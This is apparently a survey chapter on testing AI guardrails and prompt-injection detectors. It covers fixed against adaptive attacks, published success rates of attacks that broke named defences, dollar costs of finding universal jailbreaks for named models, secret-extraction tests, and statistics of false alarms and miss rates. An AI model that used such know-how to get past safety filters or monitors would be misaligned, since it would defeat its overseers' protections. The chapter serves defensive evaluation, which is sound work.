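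X-Teaming succeeded four times as often as ActorAttack even with no guardrail, so the gap between them doesn't come only from the filters. The change within each column better shows the filters' effect. Applying GuardReasoner to answers cut the success of ActorAttack, the fixed attack, by about half but had no visible effect on X-Teaming, the responsive one.

### Injections in tool output

For an agent, a test item also includes the tool calls and what they return. To test for prompt injection, the developer plants an instruction in a returned email, web page or table and checks whether the detector flags it. The harmless test items also need to include emails and tables.

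Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* shows why both the data format and the harmless examples in a test matter. It ran ten open detectors on attacks hidden in 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables. The post recommends PIGuard, which caught 96% in emails and 94% in tables.

PIGuard's published precision (the share of its flags that were real attacks) implies that it flagged about a quarter of the 11,248 harmless items. Those items were chat prompts from a public set, with no ordinary emails or tables. The test therefore doesn't measure how often PIGuard would interrupt an assistant that reads a company's mail.

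### Single steps and finished runs

A tester can score an agent guardrail on each proposed action or on the finished run. *ATBench* (2026) labels each recorded run as safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps. This suits a tool that reviews runs afterwards. A guardrail meant to prevent harm has to decide before the action, without seeing the result, so a correct verdict on a finished run doesn't show that it would have stopped the right step.

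Some filters can't process a whole run at once. ShieldGemma accepts at most 8,192 tokens, and some runs in the tests for *AgentDoG* (2026) were longer. For such filters, *AgentDoG* splits the run into turns and labels the whole run unsafe if any exchange between the user and the agent is flagged. False alarms then add up as they do in a long conversation.

TS-Bench, a test set from *ToolSafe* (2026), scores individual tool calls. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, ran chat filters and agent guardrails on it and reported F1, a score that combines the detection rate with precision and is zero for a filter that catches nothing:

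| Guardrail | Steps from AgentDojo (injections) | Steps from AgentHarm (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| TS-Guard (built for agents) | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| StepGuard (built for agents) | 93.0 | 75.2 |

The chat filters did well when the user's own request was harmful, but very badly when an injection had caused the agent to take unsafe steps. Qwen3Guard caught practically none of the unsafe steps in AgentDojo, yet its accuracy there was still about 71% because most of the steps were safe. Reporting accuracy alone would have hidden this failure.

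Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard's training data with a method that would also suit a test suite. They generated a run with one unsafe action, kept everything before that action, and wrote two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, it notices the danger and finishes the task another way. They also added a harmless run that uses the same tools. A guardrail can't classify these runs correctly from the tools or the opening alone, because safe and unsafe runs share both.

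StepGuard was also tested in live agents on two benchmarks. It reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' success at their intended tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. That drop could not have been measured on stored steps, because it depends on what an agent does after being blocked.

### Simulating the tools

A tool's result often depends on things outside the conversation, such as files or database contents. If a new model or a guardrail's block makes the agent act differently, the agent makes tool calls whose results were never recorded. Letting an untested agent act on real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

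One solution is to have a language model make up the tool results. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, whose replays of chat traffic served to forecast misbehaviour, tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The runs came from the company's own staff. GPT-5.5 continued the recorded runs while GPT-5.4 played the tools, with up to four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any failures
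- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the same opening followed by a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the team tested helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to add up.

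This result is impressive, but a simulated tool output can look real and still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a file contains no passwords when it does, the judge may not notice, and the agent never faces the decision that the tester cares about. The team also refined the prompts for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded runs with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

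Testing a guardrail this way is probably harder than testing a model. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A block often forces the agent onto such a path, so developers should measure realism separately on the steps that follow a block. The recordings include real examples for comparison only if the old guardrail also blocked some actions.

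## Testing against an attacker who adapts

The attacks in a stored suite are fixed before the test begins, but a real attacker can see what a guardrail blocks and change the next attempt. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the possible ways to disguise a forbidden request, and so detects about 99% of the attacks in a fixed suite. An attacker who tries disguises at random will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that passes, and can then reuse it for every later request. The filter will catch none of those requests, even though its score on the suite is still about 99%.

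An attacker who learns from each failure will usually get past a guardrail sooner than one who doesn't. To find out how well a guardrail stops such attackers, testers need adaptive attacks, which they revise based on how the guardrail responds.

### The lesson from image recognition

Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how the defence works. Machine-learning researchers had to relearn this in the 2010s when they studied adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* how variants of simple, known attacks kept defeating defences published at leading conferences. One 2017 paper showed how to get past ten methods of detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images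 didn't give lasting protection, but generating new attacks against it as it learned did help.

Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has repeated the mistake. Most developers test a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Some state this limitation clearly. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, specifies that its attacker gets no feedback from the detector and never adapts its inputs, so its scores apply only to static attacks.

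### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They picked a method to suit each defence, usually a program that proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best attacks to write the next batch. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but let through more than 95% of the new ones. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

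Four of the 12 defences were guardrails that detect prompt injections. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against detectors from Protect AI, Meta (Prompt Guard) and Google (Model Armor), and 71% of the time against PIGuard, which had caught 96% of the attacks hidden in emails in Mozilla.ai's test. Lowering the detectors' thresholds would probably not have solved the problem, because many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages and the detectors already flagged more harmless material than the other defences did.

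These figures are for a well-informed attacker. After each attempt the program received the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, whereas the outsider who emails the office assistant learns only whether the files arrive. But withholding information from the attacker doesn't seem to help much. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

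The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who had limited information and feedback. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants succeeded every time and the program 69% of the time. (The participants' figure is for the whole group, so one person working alone would presumably do worse.)

### Measuring the gap

In CAISI's hijacking test, the target model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, so a fixed suite would have shown clear progress. But new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The team developed them only on office tasks, yet they also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system.

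Repeated attempts also help an attacker, as they did in CAISI's test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an adaptive attack program against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The program's success rate at hijacking the model was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

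*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on agents with seven defences, including Prompt Guard and PIGuard. For each defence, it reports the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. With Qwen3 4B as the target model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 points, and the average gap across the two models was 15.8 points.

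These averages are not directly comparable, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, which are expensive, ran on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. The choice of cases could in principle explain the whole gap. Suppose the agent would ignore the injection in half of the 420 cases whatever the defence did. The fixed attacks' 21.7% success rate over all the cases would then be 43.4% over the other half, already higher than the adaptive attacks' 41.8%.

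The results for individual defences are better evidence. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against several of them, including PIGuard, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The choice of cases probably can't explain such a large difference. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would take little work and would show whether it does.

He and colleagues also built their own defence, which trains the agent to check that each action follows from the user's task. They tested it on two models, using six adaptive attacks on 40 cases each, or 240 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 7 times (2.92%) on one model and 9 times (3.75%) on the other. This is a strong result, though the team that built the defence also chose the attacks.

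### How much effort to assume

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in a day shouldn't count as secure.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong standard. Real attackers have limited budgets and will give up if an attack costs more than it is worth, so a defender should aim to make attacks expensive and need not make them impossible. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unskilled and opportunistic attackers, who are probably much more common than experts.

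A realistic query budget depends partly on whether the attacker has to practise on the live service. One well-known attack program makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise one short string of text. A company should notice a customer sending that many suspicious requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits the number of queries in its tests for this reason, and because attackers have to pay for them. But anyone can download a publicly released guardrail and attack it on their own computer, where no one monitors the number of queries.

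Attacks developed on one model don't always work on another. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on one model and tried them on a different one, only 15% succeeded. A company that uses a public guardrail unchanged doesn't get this protection, because attackers can develop their attacks on an identical copy.

The argument from attacker effort also depends on whether attackers must repeat that effort for each success. If a jailbreak works on most requests and someone posts it online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. The effort needed to find one reusable attack therefore matters more than the average effort per success.

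### Cost to break

*TRACE* gives a simple formula for the average cost of a success:

cost per success = average effort per goal / attack success rate.

Suppose that with the guardrail in place, attackers send an average of 12 messages per goal and achieve 30% of their goals. They then send 12/0.3 = 40 messages per success. If without the guardrail they would send 4 messages per goal and achieve 80% of their goals, they would send 4/0.8 = 5 messages per success. The guardrail therefore makes attackers send eight times as many messages per success.

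The result depends on what counts as effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts only queries to the target model, while Ehghaghi and colleagues count all computation, including the attacker's own. Queries are the better measure for a company that can watch its traffic and close suspicious accounts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how many trillion arithmetic operations each of three kinds of attack needed, on average per prompt, to reach a 50% success rate. These are their results for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with no guardrail:

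| Model size (parameters) | Stock templates | Rewriting by a language model | Gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Judged by the gradient-based search, the largest model is 20 times as expensive to break as the smallest. But an attacker would use the templates, for which the cost rises by a factor of only 2.8. A tester who tries only sophisticated attacks can therefore greatly overestimate the cost to break. (All these costs are tiny in absolute terms, since a modern graphics processor can do hundreds of trillions of operations a second.)

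FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has estimated the cost in dollars for leading commercial models and their safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. These were the results in July 2026:

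| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's experience raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5, and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any particular model, so someone who did might have found more that worked.

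The dollar figures are much less certain than the ranking. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24, which appears to be the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives a more elaborate estimate, which assumes that an attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it unless it works on at least half, and tests the remaining combinations on about a hundred more to check that they are reliable. This estimate also counts near-copies as less than one jailbreak each. It comes to $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the eight-request test. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest for the same model and subject, although Timm and colleagues report that the choice of method doesn't change the ranking.

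The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound that reflects the size of the test more than the strength of the safeguards. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with up to about 3 in 1,000 being universal. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound for biological weapons, because the random search found nothing there either. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised the bound.

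More seriously, the leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the target. Timm and colleagues excluded them deliberately and plan to add them later. The bound therefore applies to someone who tries combinations at random, and an attacker who learns from each response might spend much less. The estimates also include only the price of the queries. An attacker would have to build a toolkit similar to FAR.AI's, and might lose accounts along the way.

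Even so, a difference of more than a hundredfold between models tested in the same way is useful to know, and it is one of the better signs that defences can improve. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping determined attackers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. An earlier FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, used a rougher measure, the time FAR.AI staff needed to break each model. It concluded that some safeguards were improving a lot but all were still vulnerable.

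### A check that held

Some defences don't need to recognise an attack. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including an access token, in a target model's instructions and tried to extract them. Their attacker, a program built on a language model, sent ten attacks per round and used the results to write the next ten.

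After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. The team then let the program continue for up to 500 rounds. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier failed in round 39. Among the defences that relied on the target model, the most resistant repeated the security rules at the start and end of the model's instructions. It lasted until round 277. In the shorter test, it had leaked on only 0.4% of attacks, and those leaks revealed only a fragment of the instructions.

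The defence that held was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the instructions. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper gives this total for six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, and half of the runs had the other defences switched on as well.)

Such a check is possible because the developer knows exactly which secrets must not get out. There are only three, and code can compare every response with all of them and produce the same result each time. It doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the model to reveal a secret, because the code checks only the response.

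Nobody can make a similar list of all harmful answers. Instructions for a weapon can take any number of forms in any language, and many of their sentences could also appear in a chemistry textbook. Deciding whether such a text is harmful takes judgment, so developers use a trained classifier, and an attacker can search for its mistakes.

The count of zero leaks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The test counted leaks by searching responses for much the same strings that the code blocks, so it could hardly have found any. A secret that the model reworded or encoded would have got past the check uncounted. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, acknowledge the problem. The check guarantees only that no exact copy gets out. Keeping secrets out of the model's instructions altogether is safer, and they recommend that too.

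The other defences worked better together than the paper's summary suggests. With every defence on except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. Leaking one full secret scored 0.30, so none of the three secrets leaked in full.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) also separates what code can guarantee from what testers can only measure. In its system, outside text can never authorise an action. The researchers checked every case of this rule, and no adaptive attacker broke it. They had no such proof that injected instructions would never affect an answer's wording, and could only report that the defence stopped 94% of the attacks in a static suite.

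The developer of the office assistant can divide the work in the same way. Code can ensure that the assistant sends files only to addresses in the company's directory. The guardrail then has to catch the attacks that no exact rule covers, such as an email that causes the assistant to give its user a misleading summary.

### When an attack fails

If an automated attack never succeeds, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave as if injected instructions weren't there. With one of their models, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried an adaptive attack program, which learns to write better injections from a reward based on how well earlier ones worked. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the program couldn't improve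 because it had nothing to distinguish promising injections from hopeless ones.

Dhouib and colleagues limited their claims to static attacks and wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", though they could easily have presented these zeros as a success. Other developers should limit their claims in the same way.

A test lasts a few days, but real attackers can take months. Testers can partly make up for this by giving the attack program more feedback. A filter that outputs only "blocked" gives the same answer to a near miss and a complete failure, but its underlying score can show that an attack is getting closer. Testers therefore have good reason to supply the score, as Nasr and colleagues did, even if real attackers would never see it.

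Comparing adaptive results with those of fixed attacks can also show that the adaptive attack was weak. An attacker who can adapt can still reuse an old attack unchanged, so the best adaptive result should be at least as high as the best fixed one.

Narisetty and colleagues' test fails this check. They studied Progent, which uses ordinary code to compare each of an agent's tool calls with a list of permissions written by a language model. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, which tried to trick the language model into widening the permissions, succeeded 2.6% of the time. They suspect that disguising the injection as harmless also made the agent less likely to obey it, and they warn that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They could have run the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent, and a success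 rate well below 25.8% would have confirmed their suspicion.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) has a similar result. One part of this guardrail looks for known jailbreaks that resemble the prompt, and the adaptive attack replaced words with synonyms to weaken the resemblance. More prompts escaped this part, but the guardrail as a whole caught more of them than before, presumably because the synonyms made the prompts easier for another part to detect. A competent attacker would have noticed this and kept only the changes that helped against the whole guardrail.

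A tester can also check the attack program on a guardrail with a known gap, such as one trained without any examples of role play. If the program doesn't find the gap, its failure to break the real guardrail is very weak evidence that the guardrail is robust. People should attack the guardrail as well. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to tell these human attackers how the guardrail works, and to spend some time trying to break it themselves.

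A test that stops once the attacks have made no progress for a while can miss a later success. In Deep and colleagues' test, the scores stayed near zero for dozens or even hundreds of rounds and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A developer who reports that an adaptive attack failed should therefore also report how many attempts it made, what feedback it received and how often it succeeded with no guardrail in place.

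## Reading the scores

A guardrail's scores depend on its threshold, the mix of test inputs and how the tester found the attacks. Two guardrails with very different detection rates may be equally good, and a perfect score may be weak evidence that a guardrail will catch new attacks.

### Matching the false-positive rate

Fomin tested prompt-injection detectors from Deepset and ProtectAI on the public datasets from the leave-one-dataset-out experiments. These are the shares of prompts that each one flagged:

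| | Deepset | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 96.6% | 73.6% |
| Indirect injections (in emails, documents and tool outputs) | over 99.9% | 8.0% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts | 82.4% | 4.2% |

Deepset's detector does at least as well as ProtectAI's on every kind of attack. But a filter that flagged 82.4% of all prompts at random would catch 82.4% of the attacks, so Deepset's detector is only 14 to 18 percentage points better than chance. ProtectAI's is 69 points better than chance on jailbreaks and 4 points better on indirect injections. The table doesn't show which detector would catch more attacks if both flagged 4% of harmless prompts.

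To compare two detectors, the tester has to give them the same false-positive rate. The tester splits a set of harmless inputs in two and uses one part to find the threshold at which each detector flags, say, 1% of them. The tester then checks the false-positive rates at those thresholds on the other part and, keeping the thresholds fixed, compares detection rates on the attacks.

Matching can reverse a result. Fomin also compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with Prompt Guard 2, first at the probe's default threshold and then at a threshold that gave it Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate:

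| | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, default threshold | Probe, matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Extraction attempts caught | 100% | 79.2% | 11.5% |

The probe leads in three of the four categories at its default threshold, but in only one at the matched threshold. (According to the paper's introduction, the probe leads Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched rates, but in the paper's own figures Prompt Guard 2 leads.) The matched probe does catch 60.4% of indirect injections, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard, which flags 3.0% of harmless prompts. Which filter is better therefore depends on how many false alarms a company can tolerate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026)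 reports detection at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so readers can use the rate that suits them.

The harmless set has to be fairly large. If a detector flags 3 of 300 harmless inputs at the chosen threshold, its true false-positive rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If it flags 30 of 3,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%.

The tester also has to set the threshold again whenever the developer retrains the filter. *PIDS-Bench* trained one detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and chose the best threshold for each version on the same validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

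### Judges and their instructions

A language model acting as a judge often answers only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has no threshold to adjust. Its instructions can have a similar effect. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of its instructions and tested each on indirect injections and harmless prompts:

| Instructions | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
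| Mention indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Include three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Cast the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Much of the rise from 11% to 93% comes from the judge flagging more of everything. The "security analyst" flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so nobody could use it to protect an email assistant. But better wording can bring a real improvement. Naming the attack doubled the detection rate and cut false alarms.

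A published score for "Llama as a judge" therefore means little without the exact instructions. To compare a judge with a filter that has a threshold, the tester can adjust the threshold until the filter's false-positive rate matches the judge's. At a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, Fomin's probe caught 68.2% of the indirect injections and the judge with examples caught 46.0%. The tester can also give the judge a threshold by using the probability that its first word is "Yes" as a score, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* does.

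### Which harmless inputs

A detector's false-positive rate can be 1% on one kind of text and 50% on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service agents. These outputs are mostly short records and confirmations. PIGuard also has a high false-positive rate on AgentDojo's outputs, and it gave the highest possible score to a message saying that a password had been updated.

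An agent usually reads several tool outputs per task, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. A company running an agent therefore needs to know what share of tasks would be stopped. ProtectAI falsely flagged 30.1% of outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks.

When a filter splits a long document into windows and flags the document if any window scores too high, false alarms add up, as they do over the turns of a conversation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* calculates that a false-positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for a document with 402 windows, if the errors are independent. Two detectors' false-positive rates are therefore comparable only if both use the same unit, such as a window or a whole document.

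Even with matched rates and the right unit, a comparison holds only for the attacks in the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* set fifteen detectors to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in each benchmark. PIGuard came first on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, where it caught 95.1%. On AgentDojo it caught 2.1%. BIPIA also supplied the emails and tables in the Mozilla.ai test that PIGuard won, and PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. (The study chose its thresholds on the same harmless inputs that it reported on, so if anything the detection rates are too high.)

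Detectors' rankings by false-positive rate carried over from one benchmark to another better than their rankings by detection rate. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, τ was 0.67 for false-positive rates but only 0.28 for detection at the matched rate. A company can therefore learn quite a lot about a detector's false alarms from a benchmark that resembles its own system, but it should be much more cautious about the detection rate.

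Default thresholds also transfer poorly between test sets. At a threshold of 0.5, the model Jev caught 96.9% of harmful prompts in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test but missed 64.9% of the prompt injections in *From Detection to Decision* (2026). With false positives held to 1%, every method in that study caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a guardrail has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million requests then contain 100 attacks, of which the guardrail flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real.

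In general,

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks. When attacks are this rare, improving d hardly matters. A guardrail that caught all 100 attacks would still have only 0.99% real alarms. Reducing f to 0.05%, roughly the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged in its shadow run, would raise the figure to 16%.

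Test sets usually hide the problem because attacks make up about half of them. The best detector trained for *PIDS-Bench* had an F1 score of 0.988 on a test set that was 53% attacks. The benchmark also calculates how many of its alarms would be real if attacks were rarer:

| Attacks among all requests | Real alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89.3% |
| 1% | 43.1% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% |

In the last row, F1 would be about 0.13, even with the same detector and threshold. These figures apply only if the harmless prompts are like those in the main test set. On harmless security-related prompts from public sources, the detector's false-positive rate was 31.4%, and no threshold brought it below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more.

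The area under the precision-recall curve, another popular summary, also depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Attacks made up 88.2% of the test set in *From Detection to Decision*, so a filter that scored prompts at random would have had an area of about 0.88. The paper warns that its high scores partly reflect this imbalance.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI agents, does report the share of alarms that were real. In its test set, 8.1% of the agents' runs were rogue. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of them with 5.6% false positives, so about 60% of its alarms were real. For a monitor based on fixed patterns, only 8.9% were real, barely better than picking runs at random. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic base rate, which seems far too high for most services. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of the judge's alarms would be real.

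How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the guardrail passes flagged requests to a slower, more accurate filter, 10,000 alarms per million requests may be acceptable. If it suspends the user's account, it will suspend about 105 innocent users for every attacker.

### What zero misses allows

A guardrail that catches all 300 attacks in a suite has a measured miss rate of zero, but the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true miss rate on such attacks is below about 1%. A guardrail that misses 1% of such attacks would still catch all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

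For n attacks and no misses, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n unless n is very small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and they warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. The number of attacks needed rises quickly as the bound gets stricter:

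| To show that the miss rate is below | Attacks needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The usual formula for a margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), wrongly gives a margin of zero when the measured rate p is 0 or 1. Its margins are also somewhat too narrow in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 test items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software can calculate.

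All these bounds assume independent attacks. If the 300 attacks are variants of 30 seeds, they may provide as little evidence as 30 independent attacks, for which the bound is 9.5%.

They also hold only if future attacks come from the same source as the suite. Suppose the tester picked the 300 at random from a collection of 50,000 recorded jailbreaks. The guardrail then probably misses fewer than 500 of the 50,000, but the bound doesn't cover a jailbreak that someone invents next week. Most suites aren't random samples, because experts choose the attacks or collect whatever is available. PIGuard scored 95.1% on 2,435 attacks from BIPIA, with a calculated margin of error below one percentage point, but it scored only 2.1% on AgentDojo.

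### Many tries

Attackers can repeat an attack that works only 1% of the time. The formula for false alarms over a conversation also applies here, so the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The employee in the office example, who makes about 50 tries a day, would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day.

Real tries are not independent, though. Many filters give the same text the same score every time, so sending a blocked message again achieves nothing. Goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an attacker's goals are impossible and each try at the other half has a 2% chance. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but after 100 tries at each goal the attacker will achieve only 43% of them. For an attacker who doesn't learn, such differences always make the formula's answer too high.

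Assuming that attempts are independent can greatly overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. One attack program hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, that rate would have risen to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula suggests, because later tries are more likely to work than earlier ones, as in Deep and colleagues' test. A single-try success rate is therefore not enough to work out the risk, and it is better to measure success after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

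### Estimating the unseen types

Testers would also like to know how many kinds of attack they haven't found. Suppose a red team has made 400 successful attacks on a system, which the developer sorts into 90 types. Of these, 28 types have turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new type is

types seen exactly once / successful attacks = 28/400 = 7%.

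If any one of the 400 attacks had been found last, it would have been of a new type only if no other attack shared its type. This is true of 28 of them, so if the search continues as before, about 7% of further finds should be of types not among the 90.

According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on German naval codes in the Second World War. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image library, 447 of the paths through its code had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million.

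A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen types. If 12 of the red team's types have turned up exactly twice, it is

(399/400) × 28² / (2 × 12) ≈ 33.

The team would then have found 90 of about 123 types, or 73%, even though those 90 should account for 93% of its future finds. The missing types are ones this team rarely finds, each making up about 0.2% of its finds. Both estimates are rough because the counts are so small, and the missing types' 7% share of future finds could easily be 4% or 10%.

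The answer also depends on how the developer defines a type. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which classifies attacks from the research literature, points out that its categories are "design choices, not natural kinds". The estimate is 100% if every change of wording makes a new type, because each of the 400 attacks is then the only one of its type, and zero if the developer puts them all under "jailbreak". The developer should settle the definitions before counting, and count near-copies from one person as a single find so that someone who submits 20 versions of a rare attack doesn't make it look common.

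### Why an adversary breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate works only while the search stays the same, with the same people and tools attacking the same system. Böhme notes that claims based on it cover only the inputs that the fuzzer used can generate. Similarly, a red team that writes only in English may get an estimate close to zero and still know nothing about attacks in Hindi.

Real attackers have good reason to search differently from the red team. Someone who discovers one of the 33 unseen types will use it for every request and may share it with others. A type that would have made up 0.2% of the red team's finds can then make up most of the successful attacks on the live system. Blocking the 90 known types also pushes attackers towards the unseen ones.

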